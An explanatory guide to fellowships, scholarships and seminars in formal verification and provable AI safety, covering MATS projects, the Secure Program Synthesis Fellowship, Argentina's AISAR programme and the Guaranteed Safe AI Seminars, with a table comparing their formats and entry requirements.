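Jason Gross has offered projects on compact proofs through MATS, a ten-week research fellowship in AI safety. In an undated listing, he describes work in which the fellow trains a small model, explains how it behaves, and then writes a program that bounds how far the model can depart from that explanation. One suggested project is to have language models formalize the resulting proofs in Lean or Rocq.

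As of autumn 2026, MATS listed no track devoted to provable safety. Its Theory track included some work involving formal verification, and one group studied when AI systems can prove that their outputs are correct. MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)* describes another group, led by a Google DeepMind researcher, whose possible projects include provable defences against attacks on models and formal specifications for agents.

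The Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship, run in 2026 by Apart Research and Atlas Computing, focuses on writing and checking specifications. Its mentors include Shriram Krishnamurthi, who worked on the studies of mistakes in temporal logic. Apart Research tells mentors that similar programmes have served as work trials, so a fellow may be under consideration for a job.

AISAR, a scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires, has a looser connection with formal methods. It began with a $77,000 grant, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025), and one of its organisers was Agustín Martínez Suñé, now at ARIA. The local group BAISH lists the programme's topics as interpretability, evaluations and oversight, but its online seminar included a talk by Ammann on Safeguarded AI, announced for November 2025 in *Seminario AISAR* (Martinez Suñé, 2025). The first edition had six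 scholars, and BAISH planned for 15 in the next.

| Programme | Format | What it asks of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Gross's MATS projects | Small team, weekly meeting with Gross | Mathematical fluency, a taste for a subject such as logic or inequalities, patience with code |
| Dvijotham's MATS group | Research fellowship | Programming, some use of AI systems, mathematical maturity; formal methods a bonus |
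| MATS Theory track, autumn 2026 | Ten weeks | Fluency in formal reasoning, independence, clear writing |
| Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship | Four months, at least 8 hours a week, unpaid by default | No particular background |
| AISAR | Six months, part-time and in person, $600 a month | Advanced students |

The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars are easier to join, because anyone can register online. *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2025* (Lummis, 2025) describes monthly sessions of about an hour, split between a talk and discussion, with recordings on YouTube. *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026) lists Gagandeep Singh, who develops methods for certifying frontier AI systems, as that month's speaker. The organisers report 15 to 25 live participants, few enough for a newcomer to ask questions. One supporter values the series because MATS and similar programmes give the approach little room.

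Short events can help people who are further along. *Call for Applications* (Izsak, 2025) offered final-year doctoral students, recent graduates and postdocs free registration for a January 2026 workshop on AI and formal methods. For students, Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised a mentoring project that used theorems verified in Lean to study how people can oversee AI.

None of the programmes in the table requires experience with a proof assistant, but the Theory track looks for evidence that an applicant can do hard formal work, ideally in writing that its mentors can read. An extended version of the ReLU project could help, especially if the applicant explains in a page of plain English what the theorem covers and what it leaves out.
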